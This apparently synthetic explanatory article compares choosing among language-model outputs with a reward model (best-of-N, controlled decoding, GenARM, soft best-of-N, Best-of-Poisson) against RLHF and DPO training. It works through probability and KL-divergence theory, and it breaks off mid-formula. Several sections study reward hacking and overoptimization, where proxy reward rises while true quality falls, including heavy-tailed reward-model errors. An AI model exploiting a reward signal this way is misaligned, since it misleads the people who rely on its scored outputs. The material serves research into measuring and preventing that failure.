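# Choosing among a language model's outputs with a reward model, compared with training the model on that reward

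## How generation and selection are separated

Language models produce text by random sampling, so one model can give several different answers to the same question, some better than others. Developers who want the answers that people prefer can use training-time alignment, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until a single sample tends to be good. Or they can leave the weights as they are, draw several answers, score them and return the best one. This selection is a form of inference-time alignment, which *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes as selecting or steering a model's responses by a reward signal without updating its parameters.

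Both methods usually start with a reward model, which learns from human judgments how to score outputs. Training uses the scores to change the language model before anyone asks it a question, while selection uses them to choose among its outputs for each question.

### The generator and the reward model

The generator is the language model that produces the candidate answers. Papers often call it the reference policy or base policy, where a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

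Generators learn these probabilities from large text corpora and then, in supervised fine-tuning, from answers that people wrote as demonstrations. According to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), developers also collect comparisons between answers because tone, politeness and harmlessness are hard to pin down in a single "correct" answer, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When asked about the South African president, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The participant preferred the second answer.

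A reward model condenses many such choices into a score r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores predict an even split among raters. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% will choose the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Training adjusts the network so that its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The network is often a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

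The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 2.1 has no meaning on its own. The score is also only an estimate, so researchers distinguish the proxy reward, which a program can compute, from the true reward, which is the quality the proxy stands for. Under strong optimization, the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward falls, a failure known as reward hacking or overoptimization.

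A selector is anything that scores candidate outputs and chooses one, such as a reward model, a unit test for code, or a vote among answers. A verifier is a selector that accepts answers it judges correct and rejects the rest, though it sometimes accepts wrong answers.

### Building the preference into the weights

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers freeze the reward model and let the generator answer a stream of prompts. They then adjust the generator's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity they maximize is the average of

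r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the generator it started from. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one distribution over answers has moved from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. The constant τ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the model may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits the size of each update. It also needs fresh samples throughout training and an additional network that estimates future reward, which makes it expensive and hard to tune.

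Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. As Liu and colleagues set out the derivation, it begins from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

The ideal model is the original generator with each answer's probability scaled up or down by its reward. Solving for the reward r gives τ·log(π*/π_ref) plus a term in Z(x). Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer, but Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only that difference. The resulting loss function uses the model's own probabilities for the preferred and the rejected answer, so developers can train on the comparisons directly.

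After either kind of training, one sample per question is enough. The preference is no longer a separate part that someone could remove or replace.

### Best-of-N on one prompt

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to keep generation and selection separate. This example uses the PRISM question again, with N = 4 and answers and scores invented for illustration.

| Candidate | Answer | Proxy reward |
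|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Zuma. | −1.3 |
| 2 | Cyril Ramaphosa. | 0.8 |
| 3 | Cyril Ramaphosa, though this can change, so check a recent source. | 1.9 |
| 4 | South Africa has had several presidents since 1994. | −0.4 |

The generator runs four times independently on the same prompt. The reward model then scores each answer separately, together with the prompt. A program returns the highest-scoring answer, in this case candidate 3, and discards the rest. If another user asks the same question a minute later, the procedure starts again with the same weights.

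Only the ranking of the scores affects which answer best-of-N returns. Candidate 3 would have won with a score of 0.9 or of 90, which is why Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the correct ordering of answers as the property a reward model needs for this job. In RLHF the size of the gap also matters, because it enters the exponential. The gap of 1.1 between candidates 3 and 2 implies that about a quarter of raters would choose candidate 2, but best-of-N returns candidate 3 every time it is given those four answers.

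Selection also depends on what the generator produces. If one sample in ten is as good as candidate 3, four draws include at least one such answer with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and sixteen draws do with probability 81%. If the generator never produces such an answer, increasing N doesn't help. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) starts from a generator that can give high-reward responses by chance. Theorists use the term coverage for how much probability the generator gives to the answers a better policy would give. Experimenters use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. A perfect selector choosing among those k samples would answer that share of problems correctly.

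### From whole answers to single tokens

With best-of-N, the generator has finished before the selector starts. Other methods bring the reward in earlier, and they form a rough line:

| Method | Where the reward acts | Generator's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | on complete answers | frozen |
| Blockwise controlled decoding | on blocks of tokens, as the answer grows | frozen |
| Tokenwise controlled decoding, GenARM | on the probability of each next token | frozen |
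| RLHF, DPO | on the weights, during training | changed |

An ordinary reward model is poorly suited to the middle rows, because it learned from complete answers and its scores for partial ones may be unreliable. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Mudgal, Lee and colleagues instead trained a separate prefix scorer, which estimates the average reward an unfinished answer would earn if the frozen generator completed it. In the blockwise version, the generator writes several continuations of a fixed length, the program keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and the process repeats from there.

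Blockwise selection can save a great deal of sampling. In a test that used answer length as the reward, because length can be measured without noise, six continuations per block did about as well as best-of-50. On real preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness in dialogue, blockwise selection clearly improved on the plain generator but did not match best-of-N. When scoring finished answers, the prefix scorers agreed with human preferences on about 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the ordinary reward model. Smaller blocks generally worsened the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence.

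Tokenwise control changes the probabilities before the program draws each token, so there are no candidates to choose among. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to add a weighted reward to the log-probability of each possible token and then renormalize. Suppose the generator gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the scorer rates them 0 and 1 with a weight of 1. The second word's 0.4 becomes 0.4 × e, or about 1.09, and after renormalizing it leads by 64% to 36%. The rule has the same form as the ideal solution in the DPO derivation, applied to one token at a time. Mudgal and colleagues proved that it gives the exact optimum of a token-by-token version of the RLHF objective, though they note that this version is more restrictive than the one over whole answers.

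*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) uses a second language model as the scorer. The reward of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities that the scorer gives to the answer's tokens, so every token has its own reward. The scorer is trained on the usual comparisons with essentially the usual loss. At each step, the program raises the scorer's probabilities to a power that sets the strength of the guidance, multiplies them by the generator's probabilities, and draws the next token from the result. This needs only one pass through each model per token. Xu and colleagues show that this form of reward loses no generality, because any reward function matches some log-probability up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, and such constants cancel when answers to the same prompt are compared.

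In a test of several methods against DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, with 300 prompts and GPT-4 as the judge, GenARM won 48% of its comparisons and lost 45%. ARGS, an earlier method that applies a complete-answer reward model to fragments, won 24% and lost 71%. The near-tie is modest evidence that GenARM matches DPO, because the test used one automated judge and answers of at most 128 tokens. The large gap between GenARM and ARGS is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that a reward model used to score fragments has to be designed for that purpose.

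Selection can also be part of training. Sun and van der Schaar describe a family of methods that run best-of-N, fine-tune the generator on the selected outputs, and repeat. The fine-tuned model then produces something close to best-of-N quality from a single sample.

### What separation offers

Proponents of selection say its first advantage is that the generator stays frozen. Best-of-N needs no further training once a reward model exists, and Liu and colleagues note that developers can add it to almost any model, even one already trained with RLHF or DPO. Freezing matters most when the generator is too large to retrain. Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter scorer to guide a 70-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 2 family. On a benchmark of 805 prompts, the guided model closed more than 70% of the gap between the unguided model and its DPO-trained version.

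Keeping the reward separate also lets developers swap or mix rewards. Mudgal and colleagues found that selecting for helpfulness and harmlessness made answers longer, so they added a length penalty at inference. This returned length to its old level but lowered the win rate. PPO or DPO would have required another training run for every new mixture of rewards. GenARM also lets developers adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness at inference, and its range of trade-offs was comparable to that of a reinforcement learning method that retrains for each setting.

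Two further advantages apply mainly to best-of-N. It needs only finished text, so it works on a model that another company hosts behind a text-only interface. Token-level guidance needs the generator's next-token probabilities, which such an interface does not supply, and a scorer that works with the same vocabulary. Best-of-N also produces several complete answers, where token-level guidance produces one, so a person or a program can read them all, including the rejected ones, before any reaches the user.

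If the generator and scorer are separate, it should also be possible to replace the generator and keep the scorer. This may not work for a prefix scorer, because it estimates how one particular generator would finish an answer. Mudgal and colleagues tested this by attaching scorers built for PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, to two other PaLM 2 models without retraining. They used PaLM 2-S with length as the reward, and PaLM 2-XS with helpfulness and harmlessness. Both transferred scorers did about as well as best-of-N, the strongest baseline. They also attached a scorer to a DPO-trained version of the original model. With 8 continuations per block, that combination reached roughly the same trade-off as the scorer with the original model did with 32.

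This is good evidence that a scorer can still work after the generator is updated. The evidence that it would work with an unrelated model is weaker, because every generator came from one family and one of the two rewards measured only length.

### When candidates can be thrown away

Selection adds computation and delay to every question. Best-of-16 generates sixteen complete answers to deliver one, and the user sees nothing until all of them are finished. Blockwise selection shortens the wait to the time it takes to generate one block, but it still generates several continuations for each one it keeps.

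The other condition is that a rejected candidate must have had no effect on the world. This is easier to overlook because text answers meet it automatically, since an unsent answer changes nothing. An AI agent that operates a browser or a computer may not meet it. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) gives the example of an order on a shopping site, which is hard to undo once placed. *WebOperator* (2025) distinguishes actions that touch only temporary state, which an agent can typically reverse, from actions that modify persistent state, which may be impossible to reverse. If an agent makes four attempts at buying a ticket, the user could end up with four tickets, whichever attempt the selector chooses.

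*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which concerns software engineering agents, requires a "forkable" sandbox. A program must be able to save the sandbox's state and restore it later, and any fixed sequence of actions (up to a set length) must then have the same distribution of outcomes from the restored state as from the original. Telling the agent about its mistake cannot always replace restoring the state. In one case study in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), restoring an earlier checkpoint brought back a condition for success that written feedback alone could not repair.

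Best-of-N works almost unchanged for agents when copies of the environment are available. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran an agent ten times on each of 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. They converted each run into a short narrative of what the agent did and what changed on the screen, then had a model choose among the narratives. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, success rose from an average of 62.6% for single runs to 69.9%. Each run needs its own clean copy of the computer, which a user's live email account does not offer.

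An agent on a live system can still select before it acts, because a proposed click is only text until something executes it. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose three actions at each step and a judge pick one. When the agents also had a written tutorial for the task, choosing among three proposals raised the success rate from 51.7% to 57.4% for one mid-sized model, but only from 45.6% to 46.8% for a smaller one. Neither gain was large compared with the variation between runs. Without tutorials, two of the three models tested did slightly worse with the judge than without it at the 50-step limit.

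A judge normally has to guess what a proposal will do, so Nguyen and colleagues also tried executing each proposal in a restored copy of the virtual machine and showing the judge the real screenshots that followed. For the mid-sized model with tutorials, success went from 57.4% to at most 58.0%. When they analyzed the failures, they put much of the blame on the judge, which often could not tell from the screenshots whether the task was progressing or already complete.

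## What theory says when the reward model is right

Suppose that whenever a reward model scores one answer above another, the higher-scoring answer is better. Real reward models sometimes get this wrong, but the assumption lets us study the limits of sampling separately from scoring errors. It also makes best-of-N simple enough to describe with a few lines of probability.

### How best-of-N changes the distribution

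An answer's rank, u, is the share of the generator's outputs for the same prompt that score no higher. An answer with u = 0.99 scores at least as high as 99% of those outputs. If ties are negligible and no single answer has much probability, the rank of a new sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Best-of-N draws N such ranks independently and keeps the largest. The largest falls below u only if all N do, which happens with probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the returned answer's rank:

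N · u^(N−1)

A fresh sample has density 1 everywhere, so this expression is also the factor by which best-of-N multiplies an answer's original probability. With N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, while a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. All answers below the 83rd percentile become less likely. The factor never exceeds N, even for the best possible answer.

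The answer returned by best-of-N beats a fresh sample with probability N/(N+1). If we draw N + 1 answers, give N of them to best-of-N and keep one as the fresh sample, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh sample wins with probability 1/(N+1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses this counting argument to motivate its result.

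The KL divergence from the generator is the average, over returned answers, of the logarithm of the factor above. That is log N plus (N−1) times the average of log u. Under the density N·u^(N−1) the average of log u is −1/N, so

KL = log N − (N−1)/N

| N | Chance of beating a fresh sample | KL divergence, at most (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
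| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 |

The first few samples bring most of the gain in win rate. Going from 64 to 1,000 samples takes more than fifteen times as much computation and raises the win rate by 1.4 percentage points.

The last column is marked "at most" because the formula is exact only in the idealized case. Many papers had used it as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N returns the better answer almost every time, so its KL divergence from the generator approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula's value keeps growing and reaches 5.91 nats at N = 1,000. The win rate rises no higher than 75%, because half of all fresh samples are the same good answer and count as draws.

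Both formulas work well when answers are long and varied. If no answer has a probability above δ, the KL formula is off by at most 2N(N−1)δ, which is 0.008 nats for N = 64 and δ of one in a million. The formulas work badly for short factual questions. For example, with Google's Gemma 9B model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the KL formula was loose even at around 20 samples.

Ties have a similar effect. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) notes that best-of-N stays close to the generator when many answers tie for the top score. If a fifth of all answers pass a unit test and the test gives no other information, the divergence can't exceed log 5, or 1.6 nats, however large N is.

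### How close this comes to the optimum of reinforcement learning

The policy that maximizes average reward minus τ times the KL divergence is the generator's distribution reweighted by exp(r/τ), as in the derivation of DPO. Theorists call this the tilted distribution. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove that for any given KL budget, only the tilted distribution achieves the highest possible average reward. They also show that any policy within the same budget whose average reward is close to the maximum must be close to the tilted distribution.

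Best-of-N also reweights outputs, by a factor of N·u^(N−1). This equals N·exp((N−1)·log u), an exponential reweighting with log u in place of the reward and N−1 in place of 1/τ. Best-of-N therefore matches the optimum of reinforcement learning exactly if the reward rises linearly with the logarithm of the rank. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, for continuous rewards, this is the only case in which they match exactly. There is no particular reason to expect a reward model trained on human comparisons to meet this condition.

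Best-of-N is still very close to the optimal policy when the reward is the rank itself, so that maximizing reward means maximizing win rate. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives closed formulas for the policy with the highest win rate at each KL divergence. By those formulas, the optimal policy reaches the win rate of best-of-16 at 1.833 nats, compared with 1.835 for best-of-16 itself. The widest gap, at N = 3, is about 0.02 nats, which is too small to notice in practice.

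Best-of-n and the tilted distribution can differ when the size of a reward matters as well as its rank. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses an example with three possible answers. The table shows the results for best-of-4 and for the tilted distribution at the same KL divergence, 0.42 nats.

| | Reward | Generator | Best-of-4 | Tilted optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.016 | 75% | 32% | 47% |
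| Answer B | 0.164 | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| Answer C | 0.820 | 5% | 19% | 34% |
| Average reward | | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Win rate against the generator | | 50% | 72% | 67% |

Best-of-4 moves most of A's lost probability to B, which outranks A despite being only slightly better. The tilted distribution leaves B's probability almost unchanged and raises C's instead. It earns a third more reward, but best-of-4 wins more often. Which did better depends on whether the user cares how much better an answer is or only whether it is better. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds the same difference in regret bounds, where best-of-N is near-optimal for win rate but suboptimal for average reward.

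Another equivalence holds for long answers and doesn't depend on this choice. Yang and colleagues consider answers of m tokens and a KL budget that grows in proportion to m. They show that if N is the exponential of the budget, the average rewards of best-of-N and the tilted distribution are asymptotically equal as m grows, and the two distributions become close in KL divergence. Their proof assumes that the model draws each token independently of the ones before it, and that an answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. Balasundaram and Rameshwar remove the independence assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed window of earlier text, and their reward is a sum over neighbouring positions.

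That covers rewards such as a penalty for repetition, but not a judgment of whether an essay is persuasive, which depends on the whole text at once. The divergence that vanishes in their theorem is also measured per token, so the total over a long answer could still be large. And N has to grow exponentially with the length of the answer. The theorems help explain why best-of-N competes so well with reinforcement learning in experiments, but they give no guarantee for sixteen samples of a 500-token answer.

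### Soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson

Best-of-N has only one setting, N, and always picks the candidate with the highest reward. Soft best-of-N adds a temperature, τ. It also draws N candidates, but picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the candidate's reward. At very low τ it behaves like ordinary best-of-N, and at very high τ like a single sample from the generator.

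In the earlier example of the South African president, the four candidates scored −1.3, 0.8, 1.9 and −0.4. Best-of-4 always returns the third. Soft best-of-4 with τ = 1 returns the third 68% of the time and the second 23% of the time. With τ = 0.5, it returns them 89% and 10% of the time. Soft best-of-4 therefore depends on the size of the gaps between scores, as reinforcement learning does.

For a fixed τ, soft best-of-N converges to the tilted distribution with the same τ as N grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most

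(1/N) · sinh²(1/(2τ))

and that no better rate than 1/N is possible in general. With 16 samples and τ = 0.5 the bound is 0.09 nats, which is a useful guarantee. With τ = 0.1 it is over 300 nats, which is no guarantee at all, and bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 55,000 samples.

The catch is that τ = 0.5 is a mild setting. If rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the tilted distribution at that temperature beats a fresh sample only 66% of the time, less often than best-of-2 does. Lowering τ makes the target more ambitious and the approximation worse, so a small pool can't closely imitate a strongly optimized policy. Raising N alone doesn't get around this. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the divergence of soft best-of-N from the generator by

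log( N / (1 + (N−1)·e^(−1/τ)) )

for rewards between 0 and 1. As N grows this approaches 1/τ and never passes it, so at τ = 0.5 no amount of sampling moves the policy more than 2 nats.

Best-of-Poisson takes another route. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, keep the rule of returning the top candidate but make the number of candidates random: one, plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The chance that the returned rank falls below u is then u·e^(−μ(1−u)), and differentiating gives the density

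(1 + μu) · e^(μ(u−1))

If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the tilted distribution has a density at reward u proportional to e^(u/τ). Best-of-Poisson's density has almost the same shape, because its extra factor, 1 + μu, changes slowly near the top of the ranking, where most of its probability lies. Khalaf and colleagues compared the two policies' KL divergences from the generator at equal average reward. They found numerically that Best-of-Poisson's divergence was at most 0.007 nats above the optimum for every μ.

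Best-of-Poisson is only slightly more efficient than ordinary best-of-N, which is already within about 0.02 nats of the optimum under the same assumption. The more useful difference is that μ can take any positive value, so Best-of-Poisson can be set anywhere between the 0 nats of best-of-N at N = 1 and the 0.19 nats at N = 2.

Khalaf and colleagues say that assuming uniform rewards loses little generality, because a developer can always convert scores into ranks. This is true for the sampling procedure, which depends only on the order of the candidates. But converting scores into ranks changes the reward, and therefore the optimum for reinforcement learning, so Best-of-Poisson approximates a model trained to maximize win rate rather than the original reward. In the three-answer example above, it would have the same difficulty as best-of-4, because ranks don't show that C is far better than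 B while B is barely better than A.

### Good answers that are missing from the pool

Even a perfect reward model can only pick a good answer if the pool contains one. In the earlier calculation, a good answer turned up in one sample in ten. If it turns up with probability p instead, the chance that N samples include at least one is 1 − (1−p)^N.

| p | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 1,000 | N for a 95% chance |
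|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 81% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 15% | 47% | nearly 100% | 299 |
| 0.0001 | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.6% | 9.5% | about 30,000 |

If each sample has a small probability p of being a good answer, getting at least one good answer with 95% probability takes about 3/p samples. A good answer that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many samples, and the sampling must be repeated for every question. The user usually cannot know p beforehand.

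A plateau in results is hard to interpret. Beirami and colleagues computed an example with five possible answers, in which the best has a probability of 0.0001 and the other four share the rest equally. As N rises, the divergence between best-of-N and the generator soon levels off, because best-of-N returns the second-best answer nearly every time. It starts to climb again only near N = 10,000, when the best answer begins to appear among the samples. A developer who stopped at 1,000 would probably conclude that drawing more samples would not help.

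p is often small for long answers. Suppose that a solution has ten independent steps and the generator gets each one right half the time. A complete solution is correct with probability 1/1,024, and best-of-4 finds one 0.4% of the time. If a selector could instead choose among four attempts at each step before the generator continued, the whole solution would be correct 52% of the time, for roughly the same amount of generated text. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* makes this comparison more generally, for rewards that add up over independent parts, and finds that selecting whole blocks becomes inefficient as the blocks get longer. It acknowledges that in language models the parts are not independent and the rewards do not add up this way. The advantage also depends on a scorer that can reliably judge unfinished work.

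### The logarithmic limit

Expressing the same limit as a KL divergence allows a comparison with training. Best-of-N's divergence from the generator is at most log N − (N−1)/N nats, so each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples per question to reach 10 nats.

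For a policy that training has moved 30 nats from the original model, the number of answers needed is on the order of e^30, or ten trillion. A system generating a thousand answers per second would need more than three centuries to produce that many for one question.

Small changes can add up to 30 nats over a long answer. The earlier example of tokenwise control raised one word's probability from 40% to 64%, a divergence of 0.12 nats. Over an answer with 250 choices of that kind, the divergence from the generator reaches 30 nats. A trained model makes all 250 adjustments in a single pass, whereas best-of-N has to sample a complete answer in which every choice came out right by chance.

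If the generator gives a particular answer probability p, a policy that always returns that answer is log(1/p) nats from the generator in KL divergence. At 30 nats, p is e^(−30), so sampling would need a pool of about e^30 answers to find it. Training can raise the probability of such a rare answer to an ordinary level if it gets a useful signal toward that answer.

### Why equal KL divergence does not mean equal behaviour

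KL divergence doesn't show in which direction a distribution has moved. OpenAI's post gives a case where the divergence is easy to calculate. If a policy samples from the generator until the answer falls in a chosen set, its divergence from the generator is the negative logarithm of that set's original probability. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are correct. A policy that returns only the correct answers and one that returns only the wrong answers are then both 0.69 nats from the generator. Beirami and colleagues treat a small divergence as a sign that the model has largely kept its original capabilities. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but on a single prompt like this one, 0.69 nats is enough to remove every correct answer.

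Policies that favour high-reward answers can also differ at the same divergence from the original model. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-N with rewind-and-repeat, which samples until an answer passes a fixed reward threshold. When the threshold is set to match the divergence of best-of-16, 1.84 nats, it admits the top 16% of answers. Rewind-and-repeat never returns an answer from below that group, while best-of-16 does so about 6% of the time. Best-of-16 still has the higher win rate, 94% against 92%, because it returns the very best answers more often. Rewind-and-repeat needs only about six samples on average, so a developer more concerned about computation than about divergence might reasonably prefer it.

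So e^30 is the number of samples best-of-N needs to move as far as a trained policy has moved, and matching that policy's quality may take far fewer. Much of the divergence from training can come from changes in wording that earn no reward. Best-of-N changes the distribution only through the reward model's ranking, and OpenAI found that it gained more reward per nat than reinforcement learning at small divergences, though reinforcement learning needs less computation at large ones. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured reward against KL divergence for both methods and found that the curves have different mathematical forms.

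## What theory says when the reward model is wrong

An answer can reach the top of a reward model's ranking because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Best-of-N selects it either way, so the answers it returns are usually worse than their scores suggest. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

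### The winner's curse in numbers

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent standard normal variables (average 0, standard deviation 1). The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 × √2, or 2.50. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The top-scoring answer therefore has an expected quality of 1.25 and an expected error of 1.25.

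| N | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The winner's score is twice its quality at every N, but its quality keeps rising as N grows. Best-of-16 with this reward model does about as well as best-of-6 with a perfect one. This reward model orders a random pair of answers correctly 75% of the time, which is close to real accuracy. The ordinary reward model that Mudgal and colleagues tested agreed with human preferences on about 71% of pairs.

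Larger errors of the same kind slow the improvement but don't reverse it. If the error's standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, the chosen output's expected quality at N = 16 drops to 0.56, but it still rises with every extra sample. Noise alone therefore doesn't produce reward hacking, which depends on how often the reward model makes very large mistakes.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. In Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, most values are moderate, but the chance of exceeding a large value t falls only as 1/t³.

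Suppose the scoring error follows this distribution, quality is still normally distributed, and an answer scores 10. The probability of a quality above 10 is below 10⁻²³, while an error above 10 occurs in about one in a thousand answers. The high score is therefore almost certainly due to error, so we learn little from it about the answer's quality.

The table compares this error with a normal error of the same variance, which is 3.

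| Score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.1 |

At a score of 3, the heavy-tailed reward model is the more reliable of the two, because most of its errors are small. But its scores exceed 10 about once in 900 answers and 40 about once in 58,000, so large pools are very likely to contain scores that high. As N grows, the expected quality of the winner returns to 0, the average for a single sample, and it is already close to 0 when N is in the tens of thousands.

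If the reward model's errors are independent of quality, the answer it picks is, on average, no worse than the average for the language model's answers. It can be worse if the reward model overrates below-average answers, such as long ones padded with repetition.

Training the model on the reward doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, studies RLHF with the usual KL penalty. Khalaf and colleagues cite it as showing that RLHF can also lead to reward hacking when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

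### How much best-of-N can lose

These examples assume that we know how the errors are distributed. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what anyone can guarantee from the average size of the errors alone. They consider one prompt, with rewards between 0 and some maximum R_max, and measure the reward model's mean squared error over the generator's answers:

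ε² = average of (r̂(y) − r*(y))² for y drawn from π_ref

Here r̂ is the proxy reward, r* is the true reward and π_ref is the generator. They then compare a selection method with some better policy π*. The difference in expected true reward is the method's regret. How hard π* is to match depends on its coverage coefficient:

C = average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) for y drawn from π*

If π* samples only from the best 4% of the generator's answers, each of those answers becomes 25 times as likely, so C = 25.

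A reward model can have a small average error and still be far off on the best answers. For example, a reward model that is exact on 96% of answers and off by 0.5 on the best 4% has ε² = 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. The policy π* returns only answers from that 4%, so the reward model is off by 0.5 on every answer π* gives. This error equals √(C·ε²), the largest average error possible on π*'s answers for these values of C and ε².

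Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can avoid this kind of loss in general. For any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the generator allows, there is a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error ε² and a policy π* with coverage coefficient at most C for which the regret is at least

¼ · √(C·ε²)

In the example, this is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra samples don't help, because the method uses only the proxy reward, which could stand for any of several possible true rewards.

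The guarantee for best-of-N is weaker. For any prompt, any ε² above 0 and at most 1, and any policy π*, if N ≥ c·C·log(R_max/ε) for a sufficiently large constant c, then

J(π*) − J(best-of-N) ≲ R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / N + √(N·ε²)

where J is expected true reward and ≲ means "at most a constant times".

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain answers as good as those of π*. The second term grows with N. Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely, so its coverage coefficient is at most N, and the argument that gave √(C·ε²) for π* gives √(N·ε²) for best-of-N.

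The best compromise is to set N near (R_max·C·log(R_max/ε)/ε)^(2/3). The regret is then at most a constant times

(R_max · C · ε² · log(R_max/ε))^(1/3)

Best-of-N's guaranteed regret shrinks roughly as ε^(2/3), while the lower bound for all methods shrinks as ε. If ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the lower bound falls by the same factor, but best-of-N's guaranteed regret falls only by a factor of about 100.

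Huang and colleagues also show that a better proof could not close this gap. They construct cases with low coverage coefficients in which best-of-N's regret grows like √(N·ε²), up to logarithmic factors. In these cases the reward model is wrong about rare answers, which appear in the pool only when N is fairly large. For every N, they find a case in which the regret is at least of order ε^(2/3). A regularized selection method from the same paper reaches the optimal rate.

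This doesn't clearly favour training, because coverage matters in the same way in the theory of training on a fixed set of preferences. Huang and colleagues also cite an earlier result that the KL-regularized optimum, which ordinary RLHF aims for, can fail to reach the optimal rate.

### Whether best-of-N is optimal after all

Adam Block, who co-wrote that analysis, returned to the question with Ved Sriraman in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (March 2026). They measure success by win rate against the generator instead of expected reward, and the reward model by its pairwise error, ε_pw, the chance that proxy and true reward disagree about which of two random answers is better, with ties counting as half.

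Their bound on the loss in win rate is

N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M(π*‖π_ref), with M = N/log(1/ε_pw)

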